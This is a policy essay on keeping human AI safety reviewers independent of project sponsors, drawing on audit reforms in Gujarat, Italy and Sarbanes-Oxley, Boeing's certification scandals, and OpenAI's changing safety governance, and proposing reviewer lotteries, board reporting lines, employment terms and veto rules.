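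The accuracy bonus is a partial exception because it started a year later than the rest. Just as the bonus began, pollution reported under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. That suggests the bonus helped, although something else could have changed at the same time.

Gujarat's regulator reformed its audit system in 2015 and made random assignment of auditors compulsory, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The same research project tested more frequent government inspections and found only modest improvements at considerable cost, according to a grant summary on Grantome. This suggests that adding more checks is a poor substitute for making the existing ones honest.

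### Bias that reviewers don't notice

Many of the Gujarat auditors must have known that their numbers were false, but an AI safety reviewer is more likely to come to sincerely share the sponsor's view. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call this moral seduction, and argue that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

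Experiments support at least part of that argument. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors five difficult accounting cases. They told half of the auditors that the company had hired them, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounting 29% of the time and the second group 21%, even though the client was imaginary and no auditor had to defend an answer to it. The auditors' own valuations differed in the same direction, but not by a statistically significant amount.

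In a second experiment, 112 members of the public worked in groups of four, playing the buyer of a fictional company, the seller, and an adviser to each. Everyone read the same information. After giving public advice, each adviser gave an estimate of the company's value that only the experimenter would see. Advisers earned a bonus if this estimate was within $3 million of an expert panel's figure, which was $14 million. The sellers' advisers put the value at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million.

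The advisers knew that their roles had affected their estimates, but not by how much. Sellers' advisers thought their role had raised their estimates by about $0.9 million, and buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million. In a third experiment, 57% of advisers bet that they were within $1.5 million of the experts, and only 25% were right.

The experimenters also varied how the advisers earned their money. Some received a fixed fee, some a share of the client's gains, and some could hope for future business from the client. The form of payment made no significant difference to the bias in their private estimates, though with so few people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Advisers on a fixed fee leaned towards their client even though they had nothing to gain from it. Paying reviewers from a neutral budget is therefore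 unlikely to be enough if they still feel that they work for the sponsor.

These were small-stakes games, and some advisers may have kept their private estimates close to their public advice to avoid looking inconsistent, so evidence from people doing their usual job is valuable. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, Murrie and Boccaccini invited 118 experienced forensic psychiatrists and psychologists to a workshop in exchange for paid work on the files of sexually violent offenders. The researchers led some to believe the prosecution had hired them and others to believe the defence had. Those who thought they worked for the prosecution tended to give the same offenders higher risk scores. UVA Health's *Bias in the Courtroom* reported that not every expert showed the bias, but most pairs of opposing experts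 differed by more than chance would explain.

In a newer experiment with more mixed results, Otzipka and Volbert (2026), *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 people with training in credibility assessment to evaluate an abuse allegation for the defence, for the victim's side or for the court. The three groups' final credibility ratings did not differ significantly, but those working for the defence put more emphasis on evidence against the allegation than those working for the victim's side. Half of the participants used a structured method that compares each piece of evidence with every competing hypothesis, which made no significant difference. In an AI review, a similar bias could change which test results go into the report even if it didn't change the verdict.

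Telling reviewers to be honest is not enough, since most already think they are. Threatening them with punishment has a similar weakness, because it assumes they can tell when they are biased. Disclosing a conflict of interest might even backfire. According to Management And Accounting Web, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore argued in 2002 that disclosure may make auditors more biased.

It makes more sense to keep the reviewer from taking the sponsor's side in the first place. An engineer who helped write the case for launching a model should not review that case, even if she is scrupulous and has nothing to gain.

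Letting sponsors choose their reviewers creates a second problem. When experts agree with the side that hired them, being hired may have swayed them, or that side may have hired them because they already leaned its way. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* points out that field studies can't easily tell these apart. A sponsor who picks the reviewer can benefit from both effects. Drawing lots prevents the sponsor from picking a reviewer who already leans its way.

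### What Sarbanes-Oxley changed

The United States took a smaller step for company accounts after a series of financial scandals. The *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* moved the power to hire auditors from a company's managers to its audit committee, a group of directors independent of management. The committee also oversees the auditor's work and sets its pay, according to EY (2017), itself a large audit firm. Under later rules, stock exchanges may not list a company unless its auditor reports directly to this committee and the committee has suitable funding of its own, according to FindLaw's *SEC Adopts Final Rules Requiring Listing Standards for Audit Committee Independence*. The Act also bars a company's officers from coercing or misleading its auditors.

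The equivalent for AI would be a board committee that appoints the reviewers and sets their budget. That would be a significant change at OpenAI, where leadership makes the appointments. A rule against coercing or misleading reviewers would also help, because a reviewer could cite it if a sponsor threatened her or withheld a test result. It would not address a bias that neither of them had noticed.

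The Act is less thorough than the Gujarat reform because the audited company still chooses and pays its auditor, though through different people. Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform anywhere, including the Act, that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives. Comparing audits before and after 2002 can't isolate the effect of having audit committees hire auditors, because the Act covered all listed companies and created a regulator to inspect auditors at the same time.

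Sarbanes-Oxley requires the partner in charge of a company's audit to step aside after five years, but the company may keep the same audit firm indefinitely. Three former heads of the US securities regulator supported compulsory rotation of audit firms, but Congress left it out of the act. In 2014 the European Union required listed companies, banks and insurers to change audit firms after ten years, or up to 24 in some circumstances (FM magazine, *Mandatory audit firm rotation rules published in EU*, 2014).

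Federsel (2024), in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations*, studied which issues European auditors reported as most important. New firms seemed to take a fresh look, whereas new partners within the same firm had less influence, possibly because audit firms replace their people gradually. However, the issues a new firm chooses are not necessarily more accurate, and Federsel describes the wider research on rotation as inconclusive. Rotation also requires enough people to rotate, and the number of auditors and audit firms in the EU has fallen significantly since the EU's audit reform, with a few firms still dominating the market, according to Thomadakis (2025), in *A decade of EU audit reform*.

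### Drawing lots across Italy

Italy has tried random assignment on a much larger scale than Gujarat. Its towns must have professional auditors who check their budgets and advise them throughout the year. Until 2012 the mayor effectively chose the auditor. Under a 2011 law, the interior ministry's local offices now draw names from a list. For each post a computer draws three names in order, and the town must take the first person who is eligible and willing. About 20% of those drawn first decline, most often because they live too far away.

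Each town switched to the new system when its auditor's three-year term ended, so some switched years before others for reasons unrelated to their finances. In *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, Vannutelli (2022) used these differences in timing to study 5,603 towns. Before the reform, 31% of auditors lived in the town they audited, and 57% got a second term. Both figures fell to about 1% or less. Towns that had switched increased their budget surpluses by 8% and their debt repayments by 9%, mostly by collecting more property tax from people who had been avoiding it.

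These outcomes show that the towns' finances improved, which is only indirect evidence that the audits became more accurate. But they came from a permanent law covering thousands of towns rather than a two-year trial. The effect was larger where the previous auditor had been in a first term and could still hope for reappointment, which fits the idea that auditors had been trying to please the mayor.

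In 2019 the larger towns won back the right to choose the heads of their audit committees. A company that assigns reviewers by lottery should expect its most powerful sponsors to try to regain the same kind of control, and should give the board rather than management the power to change the rules.

### A lottery for AI reviews

An AI developer could combine these ideas fairly cheaply. It would start with a list of qualified reviewers, grouped by specialty, and a small office that no sponsor controls. Because internal audit reports to the board, it could run the office.

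When a project is registered for review, the office decides which specialism it belongs to. Sponsors should not make this choice, because they could relabel a project to send it to a lenient group. The office then excludes anyone who worked on the project and draws a reviewer from the rest of that group. A sponsor may object to the reviewer only by naming a conflict of interest, and the office decides whether the objection is valid. Without this limit, a sponsor could choose one of three eligible reviewers by rejecting the other two.

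A central budget would cover the reviewers' salaries, their tests and any outside experts. Each division would pay a fixed yearly contribution regardless of how many reviews it needed or how they turned out, since charging for each review would give sponsors another reason to avoid reviews. The budget also has to cover the cost of the work, which the old audit price in Gujarat did not.

Finally, the office would randomly select 20% of projects for a second review. It would select each one only after the first reviewer had filed her verdict, so that she could not know in advance which of her reviews someone would check. The second reviewer would work from the same evidence without seeing the first verdict, and the decision-maker would receive both verdicts.

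Suppose a company has eight reviewers and thirty projects a year, divided like this:

| Specialism | Reviewers | Projects a year | Average first reviews per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 3 | 12 | 4 |
| Biology and chemistry | 3 | 12 | 4 |
| AI self-improvement | 2 | 6 | 3 |

If a first review takes one person six weeks and a second review takes three, the 30 first reviews and six second reviews take 198 weeks of work. Eight people who each work 44 weeks a year have 352 weeks, which leaves time for training and for projects that turn out to be difficult. The second reviews add only 10% to the time spent on first reviews.

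The workload will be less even than the table suggests. With purely random draws, there is about a one in five chance that one of the three cybersecurity reviewers gets seven or more of the twelve projects. The office could leave a reviewer out of the draw while she has two reviews open. But a sponsor might then wait to register a project until the strictest reviewer was busy, so the office should fix the dates of the draws in advance.

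The threshold model from the previous section gives a rough estimate of the benefit of assigning reviewers by lottery. Suppose one of the three cybersecurity reviewers is lenient and misses 50% of unsafe projects, while the other two miss 16%. Over five years they see 60 projects, of which 12 are unsafe. If sponsors always choose the lenient reviewer, about six unsafe projects go ahead. With a lottery, about three do. The lottery also blocks about five safe projects instead of one, so sponsors will have some legitimate grievances.

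The second reviews would catch few mistakes directly. If the first reviewer wrongly approves an unsafe project, the office has a 20% chance of drawing it for a second review, and a careful second reviewer then has at best an 84% chance of objecting, or about 17% overall. The real chance is lower, because both reviewers rely on the same tests and may be misled in the same way. The second reviews are mostly valuable as a deterrent, since a reviewer who softens three verdicts in a year has about a 50% chance that at least one of them gets a second review.

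With only six second reviews a year, the company could not grade individual reviewers, because it would take nearly seven years to collect five checks on the average reviewer. The results could still show whether the review body as a whole was becoming more lenient, and planted test cases could add more data.

The company should probably not copy Gujarat's accuracy bonus either. The engineering colleges measured a physical quantity, whereas a second safety reviewer would offer another opinion. Paying reviewers for agreeing with each other would encourage them to guess what a colleague would say.

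A lottery also can't correct a bias that everyone on the list shares, so it protects reviewers much better from a particular sponsor than from their employer. The auditors in Gujarat and Italy were outsiders, but AI reviewers work for the company that wants to launch the model, and all eight may hope it succeeds.

### When few people understand the model

An obvious objection is that some reviewers know the model better than others. Perhaps a dozen people understand a new model's oddities, and most of them helped build it. A reviewer new to the model may miss something that a more familiar colleague would notice, or may have to rely on the sponsor's team to explain the results, which gives the sponsor a way to influence her.

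The Italian evidence partly supports this objection. The reform had larger effects where the auditors had more expertise, and Vannutelli sees a possible trade-off between avoiding bias and keeping information. To guard against this problem, the law let anyone certified for two years audit a village but required auditors of towns with more than 15,000 people to have ten years' standing and two previous municipal appointments. The reform still had sizeable effects in these larger towns. An AI company could similarly limit the draw for its most capable models to senior reviewers, provided enough of them remained for a real draw.

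Longer assignments would also help. Duflo and colleagues suggest them for complicated clients, whose books take an auditor time to learn. In the example above, suppose a reviewer needs four weeks to learn an unfamiliar model. If every first and second review began with a newcomer, learning would take 144 weeks a year, nearly all the spare time. If the thirty projects involved ten families of related models, and the office drew a reviewer for each family every two years, learning would take about 44 weeks a year, including the time for second reviewers. The sponsor should have no say in whether an assignment continues, or the reviewer would be in the same position as an Italian auditor hoping for a second term.

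The company can also have different people explain a model and judge it. The engineers who built the model can answer the reviewer's questions in writing, so that a second reviewer can check the answers later. The reviewer needs to know enough to ask good questions and recognise an evasive answer, which is demanding but requires less expertise than building the model.

Some specialisms may have only one qualified person, which leaves no pool to draw from. She should still do the review, but the office could draw a second reviewer from a neighbouring specialism, or bring in an outside evaluator, to write a separate verdict on every project she handles. Organisations that only deploy AI will often be in this position. A hospital with one informatics specialist could share a pool with other hospitals, so that the person judging its new diagnostic system doesn't work for the department head who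 wants to buy it.

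## Protecting reviewers' reporting lines and careers

A lottery can stop a sponsor from choosing who reviews a project, but the reviewer still has a manager who rates her work, sets her pay and decides whether to recommend her for promotion. If that manager wants the project to launch, or answers to someone who does, the reviewer has much the same reason to soften her verdict as the auditors in Gujarat had. Boeing has spent several years trying to solve this problem, under close outside scrutiny and with mixed results.

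### Boeing's certifiers

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates some of the work of certifying airliners to manufacturers through a scheme called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). Boeing's ODA unit has over 1,000 members, who approve designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft on the FAA's behalf while working for Boeing. They are in a similar position to AI safety reviewers, except that they act with a regulator's authority. An AI reviewer's authority usually comes only from company policy, so any pressure that sways reviewers at Boeing would probably sway reviewers at an AI company more easily.

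Boeing surveyed its staff about pressure in November 2016, about two years before the first of two 737 MAX crashes that together killed 346 people. DeFazio and Larsen, who led the congressional investigation of the 737 MAX, reported that 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. According to The New Daily (2020), the 39% were employees who represented the FAA. The survey measured perceptions, so it can't show how many approvals would have been refused without the pressure. But if more than a quarter of staff worry about reporting pressure, a low number of complaints is weak evidence that pressure is rare.

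In August 2020 the FAA sought to fine Boeing $1.25 million. It alleged that Boeing managers had harassed workers to make them inspect faster, threatened to replace them, and pressed them to inspect an ineligible aircraft, according to Insurance Journal's *Boeing Facing $1.25M Fine by FAA for Undue Pressure* (2020). After a manager in the ODA unit reported undue pressure, Boeing declined to interview that manager for a promotion, even though the FAA considered the manager highly qualified. Retaliation of this kind is hard to prove, because a company can nearly always say that it preferred the other candidates.

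That December, Congress made it illegal for a manufacturer's supervisors to interfere with unit members (Justia, *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members*, 2020). The law defines interference as "blatant or egregious" statements or behaviour, such as threats, that a reasonable person would conclude were meant to influence a unit member improperly, or as duties outside the unit that conflict with a member's certification work (FindLaw, *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members*).

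The first part sets a high bar, since a supervisor who gives a stubborn reviewer a mediocre rating or leaves her off a shortlist has not done anything blatant. An AI company could usefully copy the second part, which would cover an engineer who reviews one model while working towards a deadline on another.

A 2021 Inspector General report found that Boeing's ODA structure did not ensure adequate independence, according to Ars Technica's *Boeing faces $3.1M fine for door plug blowout, hundreds of safety violations*. That year, Boeing separated the administration of its ODA unit from the company's design engineers and business units, and in 2022 it gave unit members an ombudsperson, a neutral third party to advise them.

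An expert panel required by Congress then examined the results, drawing on more than 250 interviews and 4,000 pages of Boeing documents. In its February 2024 report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, the panel found that the restructuring had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation. But managers could still retaliate through salaries and through furlough rankings, which affect who is sent home without pay first. Some unit members reported that their leaders had begun to treat them differently or had changed their assignments when they hadn't requested it. According to ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts*, some employees said they did not get an expected raise after they brought up safety concerns. Boeing said that it strictly prohibits retaliation.

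The new reporting lines existed mainly "on paper". Some engineers in the unit had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. An engineer's company supervisor, who controlled her pay and career path, also took part in the annual audit of her certification work. A manager with power over ratings, promotions and discipline could end up investigating a safety report from within his own reporting chain.

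The protections also had a drawback. Some engineers told the panel they hesitated to talk to unit members about compliance, and some said a heated discussion could look like interference. The panel thought poor information sharing during design might be hampering the engineering. An AI company could easily create the same problem. If a research lead fears a complaint whenever she argues with a reviewer, the reviewer will hear fewer arguments and learn less about the model. The rules should therefore state plainly that disputing the evidence is allowed.

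The FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). In September 2025, the FAA (2025) proposed fines of $3,139,319 for violations at Boeing between September 2023 and February 2024. In one violation, a Boeing employee from outside the ODA unit pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. The member had already determined that the aircraft did not comply with the standards.

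So neither the law nor the new organisation chart had stopped the pressure by early 2024. The violations ended in the month the panel reported, so we can't tell from them whether its recommendations worked. Boeing also made many changes at once, and no comparable company stayed the same, so nobody can say how much each change helped. The fine was probably a weak deterrent. It was the most the law allowed, also covered hundreds of other violations, and was far less than the price of one airliner.

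### What an objection can cost

The panel also looked at how Boeing paid its executives. In 2022, product safety made up a third of an operational score that had a 15% weight in the annual bonus. That came to 5 of the 116 points the company awarded, so an executive who gave up the whole safety component to deliver aircraft on time would have lost only about 4% of the bonus. Boeing may have changed the formula since then.

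A reviewer's own incentives are usually less visible. Suppose a reviewer at an AI company is deciding whether to object to a launch. The amounts below are invented, but an employee could make a similar calculation.

| What she could lose | Assumption | Expected cost of objecting |
|---|---|---|
| Launch bonus | $80,000, which depends on the launch | $80,000 |
| Promotion | Worth $300,000 over several years, and 20 percentage points less likely | $60,000 |
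| Value of her shares | $2 million of unvested shares (shares she forfeits if she leaves), down 2% | $40,000 |
| Her job | Dismissal 5 percentage points more likely, with the loss of the same shares | $100,000 |

Objecting has an expected cost to the reviewer of $280,000, even though nobody has threatened her. Abolishing the launch bonus, the most obvious conflict of interest, would remove less than a third of that. The largest part comes from a small chance of dismissal, because she would lose so many shares with the job. A company could remove most of this cost by letting the shares continue to vest after a dismissal, unless an independent investigator finds serious misconduct.

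Shares can also make a reviewer more careful. If a model causes a disaster, the share price will probably fall, and a reviewer who can't sell for several years has some reason to consider that risk. But shareholders bear only part of the harm that a model does to other people, whereas they lose money from a delay immediately. Paying reviewers in cash or in a broad investment fund instead would reduce this conflict of interest. The amount needs to be the same, because otherwise the best reviewers will move to the product teams.

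Some reviewers will want to move anyway. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela headed OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, until early 2025. Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, reported that he then joined a team working on healthcare applications as a self-described "intern". He said he wanted to get back to building things, and there is no sign that anyone pushed him. But where such moves are normal, a reviewer may hope to work for the sponsor of a project under review, and so have a reason to please that sponsor.

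Banning these moves would leave reviewers with no way to advance, and scarce specialists would avoid the job. The expert panel heard that experienced unit members were leaving Boeing without being replaced, even though the company offered incentive pay. A narrower rule would bar a reviewer for a year from joining any team whose project she had reviewed. That would prevent the most direct favour a sponsor could do her, though not every favour.

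### Reporting to the board

Whoever sets a reviewer's pay should preferably gain nothing from the launch. Internal audit offers one precedent. Many companies use the Three Lines Model, in which the first line provides the products and services and is ultimately responsible for managing their risks. The second line supports, monitors and challenges the first. The third line, internal audit, reports to the board on whether the other two are doing their jobs. Most AI safety reviewers belong to the second line, so they can challenge a project but usually still answer to management.

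In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argues that AI companies should add the third line. Internal auditors could find risk practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risk, and act as a contact point for whistleblowers. A reviewer under pressure would then have someone outside her management chain regularly asking how the company treated her.

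Most research on the value of internal audit comes from outside AI. Schuett cites studies that link internal audit to better financial performance, stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention. Internal audit may not have caused these improvements, because well-run companies are more likely both to fund good auditors and to perform well. The Gujarat experiment gives stronger evidence about cause because it assigned factories randomly, but it tested rules for hiring and paying outside auditors, not the reporting lines of employees.

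Schuett also acknowledges that internal audit adds friction, that its benefits depend on whether auditors can recognise ineffective practices, and that senior management can capture it. Capture is the most serious limit for a reviewer's independence. Directors may meet only a few times a year, while executives are at the company every day and supply much of what directors know. An auditor whose findings go straight to the board might become more cautious about raising concerns, since a false alarm would embarrass her in front of powerful people and anger the executives she had reported. A reporting line to the board is therefore much less useful if the chief executive still sets her pay and can remove her.

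*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes audits of the model itself, of the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring), and of the company's governance. Auditing the model gives the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but it requires scarce experts and can delay releases, and its results go out of date quickly. Auditing governance is cheaper, causes less delay and produces results that stay valid for longer. It covers release decisions, escalation and overrides, and could easily extend to reviewers' ratings and pay. A company that can't yet afford the whole programme could sensibly start with governance audits.

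The company must also decide who does the auditing and how often. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists when needed. Employees can see sensitive information with less risk of leaks, but outsiders are more independent. The paper puts the average gap between major model releases at about 110 days, so a company audited once a year could make three release decisions between audits. More frequent audits would keep up better but take more of the development and safety teams' time.

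The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which many frontier developers have signed, already points towards some arrangement of this kind. Under its eighth commitment, as Gomez and colleagues describe it, a signatory must define, allocate and document responsibility for assessing how well it manages systemic risk, meaning the large-scale risks from its most capable models. The results go to the management body or an equivalent such as the board, which is responsible for oversight. The Code does not require an internal audit department or an outside auditor for this. Developers could therefore comply with very different structures, and someone judging one should ask who rates and pays the people doing the assessment.

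The head of the review body should probably report to an executive who sponsors no launches, while a board committee approves the head's appointment, pay and removal. Having every reviewer work directly for the board would probably work less well, because reviewers need daily contact with the people who build the model and directors are poorly placed to supervise technical work.

### Reorganising the reviewers

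Executives can change whom a reviewer works for without dismissing anyone. In July 2026 OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head. OpenAI had now put its safety organisation under a research lead twice in less than two years, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026).

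There is a reasonable case for the change. Chen noted in a memo that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, WIRED reported. Safety staff who work closely with researchers can raise problems early, when they are easier to fix. Glaese also had safety experience from leading the company's alignment work. But she is now responsible for both the progress of research and the people who may have to say that the research is too dangerous to continue, so in a close case she would have to put one responsibility above the other.

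A dispute followed in August over whether OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team. The Financial Times reported that in late July, weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, the company had divided the team's work by subject among senior staff in existing teams, and had described the change as streamlining before its stock market listing. OpenAI denies disbanding the team, and the newspaper has not withdrawn its report.

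The two accounts differ less than they seem to. Constantin notes that nobody disputes the assignment of biological and cyber risks to senior staff within existing teams, and that nobody appears to have lost a job. The remaining dispute is over whether a Preparedness team still exists in any meaningful sense. Constantin argued that no single team now had a complete view of the risks. OpenAI replied that the research leads for each kind of risk report to Jain, which suggests that she has that view, but one executive with many other duties may not fully replace a team.

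Some of this had happened earlier. OpenAI moved the team's first head, Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning in July 2024, and Candela took over. When Candela stepped down, a spokesperson told Obsolete that preparedness work was already spread across several teams and that the Safety Advisory Group now handled all governance. So the change in July 2026 may have been smaller than "disbanded" implies, and the team had been losing its separate identity for more than a year, with little public notice.

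When a reviewer changes teams, her new manager matters more than the team's name. A biology specialist who moves from a central risk team to one that also has to ship products may keep her title and salary, but a manager with a deadline may start writing her performance reviews. A sponsor who wanted a more favorable verdict could arrange such a move and justify it as efficiency. Protecting reviewers only against dismissal would not prevent this. Nothing public shows that it happened at OpenAI.

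Many senior safety staff have also left. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Heidecke, head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, chief futurist Joshua Achiam, and Sandhini Agarwal, who chaired the Safety Advisory Group in 2025. These departures are poor evidence of pressure, since people leave for many reasons, but they show how quickly a reviewer can lose the senior colleagues who would have defended her.

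David Robinson, who had led OpenAI's safety reports for 12 launches, resigned in October and wrote in The Atlantic that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". He blamed the culture of sprinting from one launch to the next rather than a missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Robinson had also led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, so his doubts about what rules can do deserve some weight. OpenAI said it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Some online commenters replied that people who resign from AI companies over conscience should disclose how many shares they held and sold, according to *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. The remark was unkind, but it points to a real difficulty, since a reviewer with unvested shares and a mortgage can't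 resign as easily as a wealthy colleague.

The same article describes OpenAI's dismissal of three alignment and safety researchers, reported on 2 October. The company said an investigation had confirmed that they mishandled sensitive information. Achiam, who had left in July, agreed that safety researchers should not have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets. But he argued that the kind of information they had mishandled mattered a great deal, and that OpenAI had not said enough to justify such a drastic step. As with Beiermeister's dismissal, outsiders can't tell who is right, but a trusted investigator could read the file even if security concerns kept the company from publishing it.

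### Model terms of employment

The terms below are meant for a developer with a small permanent group of reviewers and a board committee that oversees safety. They are a proposal based on the cases above, and no company has tested them all together.

- **Manager.** The head of the review body reports to an executive who sponsors no launches, and can meet the board committee without other executives in the room. Reviewers report to the head in practice as well as on the chart.
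- **Appointment.** The board committee approves the head and the members of the review body. Each serves a single three-year term and can then return to a job at the same grade, so nobody has to please a sponsor to win another term.
- **Rating.** The head rates each reviewer on the quality of her evidence and reasoning. Sponsors can correct factual errors in writing but give no score, and nobody rewards a reviewer for approving more projects or for raising fewer false alarms.
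- **Pay.** Reviewers earn as much as engineers of the same seniority. No part of their pay depends on a launch or on a product's revenue, and new awards come as cash or a broad fund instead of company shares. Reviewers sell the shares they already own on a schedule fixed in advance.
- **Other work.** A reviewer has no duties on a project she reviews, and no other deadline that depends on its launch.
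- **Next job.** For a year after a review, she can't join the sponsor's team. If she objects to a launch and the company turns her down for a promotion within the following year, she can ask the board committee to examine the decision.
- **Removal.** The board committee must approve any dismissal, demotion or transfer, and any reorganisation that gives reviewers a new manager. It receives the reasons in writing at least 30 days beforehand. If there is an urgent security concern, the company can suspend a reviewer's access at once, but it keeps paying her while an investigator from outside management examines the case.
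- **Shares after dismissal.** Unvested shares continue to vest unless the investigator finds serious misconduct.
- **Interference.** Nobody may threaten a reviewer, offer her a reward, or hint at either. Anyone may dispute her evidence, as forcefully as they like.

The rule on removal will annoy executives most, because it slows down ordinary reorganisations. But with eight reviewers, the committee would rarely make more than a few decisions a year. The company should write the terms into each reviewer's contract, so that an executive can't withdraw them by editing a policy and the reviewer can enforce them where whistleblower law offers no protection.

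A hospital or small public agency may have one reviewer and no suitable committee. It can still move decisions about her performance rating and pay from the department head who wants the system to a medical director or chief legal officer with no stake in the purchase.

The terms are weakest when the chief executive sponsors the project and dominates the board, because the same person could then influence every approval the terms require. Aviation has an outside check on appointments. Since January 2022, the unit members a manufacturer selects have had to go through a legal approval process, according to CustomsMobile's *Approval of organization designation authorization unit members*. An AI company without a regulator to do this could ask an outside body to approve the head of its reviewers, and agree to publish that body's objection if the company removes that person anyway.

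## Deciding what a reviewer's objection does

A reviewer with a secure job and no stake in the launch may still find that her objection has no effect. Most organisations follow one of four rules: the sponsor can ignore the objection, the project can continue only if someone more senior overrides the objection, the project stops until the board lets it continue, or the project stops with no appeal.

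### Advice, override and veto

If the sponsor may ignore a reviewer's objection, review is quick, and reviewers can speak frankly because little depends on what they say. This is good enough for a project whose worst outcome is a chatbot that embarrasses the company. For anything more dangerous, it leaves the decision with the sponsor, who is the person least able to weigh the objection fairly.

When only a more senior person can override an objection, the decision passes to someone who can weigh the risk against the harm from delay and has to answer for the result. This works only if that person isn't also a sponsor of the project. At Meta, the sponsor, Mark Zuckerberg, overrode the safety staff himself, so their objections were in practice advice he could ignore.

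If only the board can lift a reviewer's veto, the project stays stopped by default until the sponsor persuades the directors. They may decide slowly or simply trust the chief executive, but their workload should be manageable, since even a frontier developer would bring them only a few disputes a year.

If a reviewer has an absolute veto, the sponsor has nobody above her to lobby. The sponsor will then put more pressure on the reviewer herself, or argue that the project falls outside the veto, as xAI did with its coding model. Nobody can correct a mistaken veto either. People blame a reviewer for a disaster she let through but rarely notice the good that a delayed project would have done, so she may keep asking for more tests, especially if she answers to nobody for the delay.

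The threshold model gives a rough idea of the stakes. Of its 100 projects, 20 were unsafe, and a reviewer with a threshold of 1 objected to 17 of the unsafe projects and 13 of the safe ones. Suppose that a senior executive overrides half of her objections and a board lifts a tenth of them, and that neither can tell objections to unsafe projects from objections to safe ones.

| What an objection does | Unsafe projects that go ahead (of 20) | Safe projects stopped (of 80) |
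|---|---|---|
| The sponsor always ignores it | 20 | 0 |
| An executive overrides half | 12 | 6 |
| The board lifts a tenth | 5 | 11 |
| Absolute veto | 3 | 13 |
| Absolute veto, with the threshold lowered to 0 | Fewer than 1 | 40 |

The override rates are invented. A well-informed executive would get better results than those in the table, because most of the objections she overrode would be false alarms.

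In the last row, the reviewer has become so cautious that she stops half of the safe projects, which is what critics of vetoes fear. Compared with an ordinary absolute veto, she stops about 27 more safe projects and catches fewer than three additional unsafe ones. Her extra caution is worthwhile only if missing an unsafe project does more than about ten times as much harm as stopping a safe one. That is probably not true of a change to a chatbot's personality, but it is surely true of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, so a reviewer of such models who looks overcautious may have her threshold about right.

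A developer can let an executive who sponsors no launches override objections about modest harms, but let only the board lift objections about severe ones. An absolute veto makes most sense when there is little to judge, such as when nobody has run a required test, because the sponsor can end the dispute by running it. The developer should require reviewers to state in writing what would change their minds, so that the board can spot a reviewer whom no evidence would satisfy.

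### OpenAI's chain of decisions

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group only advises the chief executive, who can also decide without the group's participation. OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster", or block a launch by never finishing its review. That is a reasonable precaution against obstructive reviewers, but it also lets an impatient chief executive go ahead without waiting for their advice. Leadership also appoints the group's chair, who makes any final decision the group needs.

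The group has its own authority to approve the company's threat models, which describe how a model could lead to severe harm. It also decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. A rule like that might have settled the dispute over whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review.

The company also promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information, so a colleague could find out that the group had objected. But the framework doesn't require leadership to answer the objection, or to tell the board each time it rejects the group's advice.

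OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework, from May 2026, still leaves leadership to determine what risk is acceptable, because it refers readers back to the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides. Its wording does sound stricter, since OpenAI does not deploy a model without further protections if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels.

### The committee that can stop a release

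The Safety and Security Committee is above the chief executive and belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. After a 90-day review of the company's safety processes, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* announced that the committee would become an independent oversight committee. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) said the committee has the authority to delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved.

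The committee's position became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company with shareholders and a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this in return for 20 concessions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group critical of the restructuring. The committee can require measures to reduce risk, up to halting a release. On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests.

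The chief executive can override the reviewers, and the committee can override the chief executive. This is weaker than a veto that only the board can lift, because an objection from the Safety Advisory Group does not stop a launch by itself. The committee has to hear about the objection, understand it and act in time, whereas with a veto the sponsor would have to make the case to the board.

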